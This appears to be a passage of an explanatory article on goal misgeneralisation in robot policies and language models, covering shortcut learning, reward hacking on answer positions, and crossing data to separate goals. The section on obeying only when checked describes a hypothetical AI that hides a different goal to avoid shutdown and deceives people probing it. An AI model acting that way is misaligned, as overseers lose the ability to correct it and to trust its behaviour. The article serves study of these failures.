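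Missing knowledge does not seem to be the main obstacle. Yu and colleagues trained one model to write out its reasoning before moving, and its average success rate rose from 10.7 to 16.0 percent. In the arithmetic trials where this model grasped a block but failed the task, its written reasoning had identified the right answer about 90 percent of the time, but the arm still went to a different block.

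A low average loss can also hide failures in rare cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner usually earned the same reward as going to the cheese.

Let α be the share of training mazes in which the two goals require different behaviour, and let the mouse's score in each maze lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average score is within α of the best possible. If training can stop at any average score within ε of the best, it can produce a mouse with the wrong goal whenever α is no larger than ε.

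In two of the three environments that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The percentages come from small networks in grid worlds and won't carry over to robots, but the pattern fits the dilution effect that Hou and Zhao reported.

### Reaching for the old place

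Suppose none of these problems occurs, and the engineer's robot does use its instructions. In both of her kitchens, the cup happens to be on the robot's left and the drawer on its right, so the rule "reach left for 'cup' and right for 'drawer'" fits every combination of kitchen and request. A robot with this rule will respond to every instruction, but it will miss the cup if the family moves it to the other side.

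Zhang and colleagues, in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found this rule in some VLAs and the familiar scene shortcut in others. They tested six policies on five tasks from LIBERO-Object and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it, which had stood elsewhere in its own training scenes.

| Policy | Closed at the scene's usual target | Closed where the requested object used to stand | Closed on the requested object |
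|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100/100 | 0/100 | 0/100 |
| TurboVLA | 100/100 | 0/100 | 0/100 |
| SmolVLA | 167/200 | 30/200 | 0/200 |
| π0-FAST | 3/200 | 191/200 | 0/200 |
| π0 | 0/200 | 197/200 | 0/200 |
| π0.5 | 36/200 | 157/200 | 2/200 |

The scene determined what the first three policies did. The π family responded to the instruction but moved to the named object's old location, where something else now stood. An engineer who checked only whether a new instruction changed the movement would have judged the π family a success.

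Zhang and colleagues also kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the old location in 796 of 800 trials. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. A stricter count, which excludes tasks where the object had moved to another familiar spot, gives 29.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside π0.5, where the instruction can influence the movement through two pathways. In the image pathway, information from the instruction passes into the parts of the network that represent the image, and from there to the parts that produce the movement. In the direct pathway, it passes straight to the parts that produce the movement. The researchers blocked one pathway at a time without changing the image or the instruction.

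| Pathway blocked | Reaches for the moved object, strict count |
|---|---|
| None | 29/200 |
| Image pathway | 0/200 |
| Direct pathway | 64/200 |
| Both | 4/200 |

π0.5 uses what it sees to find the object, but the direct pathway often pulls the arm back to where the object was during training. When the objects were in their training positions, blocking the direct pathway still left 199 correct reaches out of 200. Both pathways lead to the same spot in those scenes, so training on them would have done little to favour one over the other.

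Their remedy, pathway-separated guidance, strengthens one pathway and weakens the other while the robot runs. π0.5 builds each movement in small steps from random noise, and at each step it predicts a direction of change, v. Zhang and colleagues measure how much v changes when they block the object names from reaching the image pathway, which gives v_g, and how much it changes when they block the direct pathway, which gives v_d. They then use

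v_new = v + 5v_g − v_d

This raised the share of trials in which the robot reached the object from 22.0 to 52.6 percent across all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, and raised success from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 percent. Fang and colleagues' guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the whole instruction, strengthens the good and bad pathways together. It reduced reaches for a moved can of alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most first grasps landed on the butter that had taken the soup's place.

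The method only amplifies an ability the network already has. It did not help with barbecue sauce, whose name hardly directed π0.5's attention to the right object. In π0, blocking the direct pathway never led the model to reach for a moved object.

### Crossing objects with positions

The engineer therefore has to check not only I(A;L|S) but also I(A;S|L), which measures how much information the scene adds about the action once the instruction is known. If each action is a reach to the left or right, and the cup is always on the left and the drawer always on the right, I(A;L|S) is 1 bit and I(A;S|L) is 0, however many kitchens she records. If the two objects change sides in half of the recordings of each request, both quantities are 1 bit, and the policy needs both the request and the object's position to choose the correct reach. She can't move a built-in drawer, but she can vary the sides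 by moving the cup and starting the robot from different places.

Chen, Hou and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm, keeping the number of demonstrations fixed at 400. They recorded the demonstrations in either one layout or four layouts in which the same instruction needed different reaches. At positions it had never seen, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials after training on one layout and 30 of 40 after training on four. Training on matched pairs, so that each update included the same instruction in two layouts, raised the number of successes to 35.

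The difference between two layouts also has to be easy to see. In an early attempt, Chen, Hou and colleagues mirrored simulated LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back. This changed how the robot had to reach but left the main objects in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent. Shifting the objects as well, or mirroring the scenes from left to right, fixed the problem.

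### Words that trigger movements

Colour words can become tied to movements, just as object names can. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a coffee-making task in which a robot has to pick the right one of two objects, so guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time. The instruction identifies the object by either position or colour. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement. The researchers then paired instructions and layouts in new ways, so that the red object was at the top.

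| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T-N1.6's results are close to what a list pairing words with movements would produce. If "top" and "blue" mean "move up", and "bottom" and "red" mean "move down", the robot gets every position right and every colour wrong. Its perfect scores on position words are therefore no evidence that it looked at the objects. Its 5 percent score on colour words is far below chance, so the instruction was clearly controlling the movement. Being-H0.5 mostly took whatever was at the top.

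### Two goals that fit the same data

These failures are examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end. The reward had been correct in every training level, but going right had earned the same amount as getting the coin.

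Such an agent can still look partly successful. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way collected a moved coin in 59 percent of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5 percent, so the trained agent probably collected most of those coins only because they were in its path.

Shah and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6" by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When they asked for 6 + 2, the model often asked a pointless question first, such as "What's 6?" The examples fit both "ask for the values you don't know" and "always ask a question before answering".

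As with the two kitchens, data that fit two goals give no reason to prefer either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves formally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralisation, but doesn't show how likely this is. Crossing removes the many wrong rules that never use the instruction, but it leaves every rule that agrees with the intended one on the recorded combinations, including "reach for where the cup used to be".

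Newer language models can also fail this way, and later training on balanced data doesn't always fix them. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school maths problems into questions with four options and rewarded models for choosing the right one. After being trained on a version of the data in which the right answer was always option A, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 percent of the time on questions with shuffled options. Its accuracy was 31 percent, compared with 82 percent after normal training. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, reasoned to the right answer but then picked the wrong option in about two thirds of its responses, as judged by another model.

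Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the options shuffled. Some recovered almost completely. But on 50 questions from other school and college subjects, two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84 percent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 percent for versions not trained on the confounded data. So later training can correct a shortcut on one topic while the model keeps using it on others.

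### Obeying only when someone will check

Suppose a system follows instructions only when it expects someone to check its work. In training, every response is scored, because otherwise it couldn't affect the loss. If the system always expects this, it follows instructions throughout training and has the same loss as a system that always follows them. This is true even if the data pair every scene with every goal, because the data still contain no responses that go unchecked.

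Shah and colleagues make this argument about two very capable systems. One does its task as its designers intended. The other has a different goal, but knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. The two behave identically in training, so even perfectly accurate scores don't determine which one training produces. Shah and colleagues did not test this argument, which also assumes that a system has its own goal and knows enough about its situation to hide it. As far as anyone can tell, the engineer's kitchen robot has neither such a goal nor that knowledge.

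A simpler version of this problem involves no hidden goal. If the demonstrator's hand was visible in every recording, a robot could learn to follow instructions only when it sees a hand. Language models do learn conditions like this. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues described earlier, models that seemed well behaved returned to bad behaviour when the prompt resembled their training prompts.

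The engineer can cross visible signs of supervision with goals by hiding the hand in half of the recordings. For a language model, developers can include prompts that suggest nobody will read the answer. But they have to score those answers too, so the suggestion is always false. A system that could detect the falsehood would still fit the data. More data of this kind makes such a system less likely only if detecting the falsehood is harder than following instructions.

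### Testing combinations that nobody recorded

The engineer can check whether the policy uses instructions in the same way elsewhere by testing combinations of scene, goal and position that she held back from training. If she draws 60 trials at random from these combinations and sees no failures, she can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate for combinations like them is below 5 percent. These trials can't show what happens when a feature that stayed constant in both training and testing changes, and no test can show what a system does when it is sure that nobody is testing it.

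The tests have to change which action is correct. In the real-robot experiment, Chen, Hou and colleagues trained a policy on one layout. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with a reworded instruction and 9 of 10 with a change to an object's attributes, but a robot that repeats its old movement passes these tests. When the object was in a new place, the same policy succeeded in only 3 of 40 trials. An average over all the tests would have hidden this problem.

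When a test fails, wider crossing often helps. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved CoinRun agents. But the improvement tends to be limited to the factors that the new data vary. Chen, Hou and colleagues trained π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial scenes in which the destinations moved around. When they later asked for a new destination, the robot wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. When they asked for a different object, it still picked up the bowl, because every instruction in that suite had mentioned the bowl.

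Software can search for the missing cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that repeatedly search for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on them. When only 1 percent of training mazes had the cheese away from the corner, all of these methods taught the mouse to go for the cheese, but ordinary training did not. They also proved that an agent whose worst case is within ε of the best possible must do nearly as well as possible on every mix of levels in the search.

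This guarantee covers only levels that the search can create, and it requires a correct reward in each. When no training maze separated the two goals, the search helped only if it could move the cheese. In a more complicated game with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score inaccurately. For robots, such a search could rearrange objects in a simulator, but it wouldn't discover a feature that the simulator lacks.

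### Looking inside the network

A network's behaviour alone often can't show which of two rules it has learned, but its internal workings sometimes can. For example, π0 and π0.5 both usually reach for an object's old location. Zhang and colleagues had to examine and block the models' internal pathways to find that π0.5 could often locate the object and π0 could not, so the two models need different remedies.

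Jiang and colleagues found that a network can contain the right information without that information determining what the robot does. Interventions therefore provide better evidence than finding the information in the network. Chen, Hou and colleagues took the internal state that π0.5's movement network reads and replaced it with the state from a different task. The arm ended nearer to that task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none when they left the original state in place. The robot never completed the other task, so the experiment shows that this state steers the arm but doesn't identify everything needed to complete the task.

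If a system behaves well only when it expects to be checked, Shah and colleagues suggest looking for signs that it knows its actions are not what people intended. They add that training against these signs may produce a system that also deceives the people looking for them.

### Which rule the network prefers

The data may fit several rules equally well, but the network's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to learn some rules before others, may favour the intended one. Some results support this. When Mishra and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5 models on maths questions whose answer was always A, the models could already do the maths and mostly kept solving the problems, even though always choosing A would have earned the same reward. Llama 3.1-8B could also do the maths but switched to choosing A, so ability alone doesn't predict which models will keep solving the problems.

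It is also hard to predict which features a network will rely on. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of trials, which means that colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that shape usually mattered more for agents trained on similar mazes with objects of different shapes and colours.

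Earlier training also matters. Brown and Young trained 96 agents to seek one object and then another. After the second stage, the agents often still valued features of the first object. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could change the agents' final preferences. An engineer who fine-tunes on crossed data after years of confounded data may therefore get a different robot from one who begins with crossed data.

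These effects are partly predictable. Brown and Young built a simple model of how each feature's value changes during training, and it accurately predicted their agents' choices, even for types of training it had not been fitted to. But the agents saw only mazes with a few objects. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a language model on the same insecure code. Some became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly across pretraining. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that choosing an architecture or training method to suit a dataset still relies largely on trial and error.
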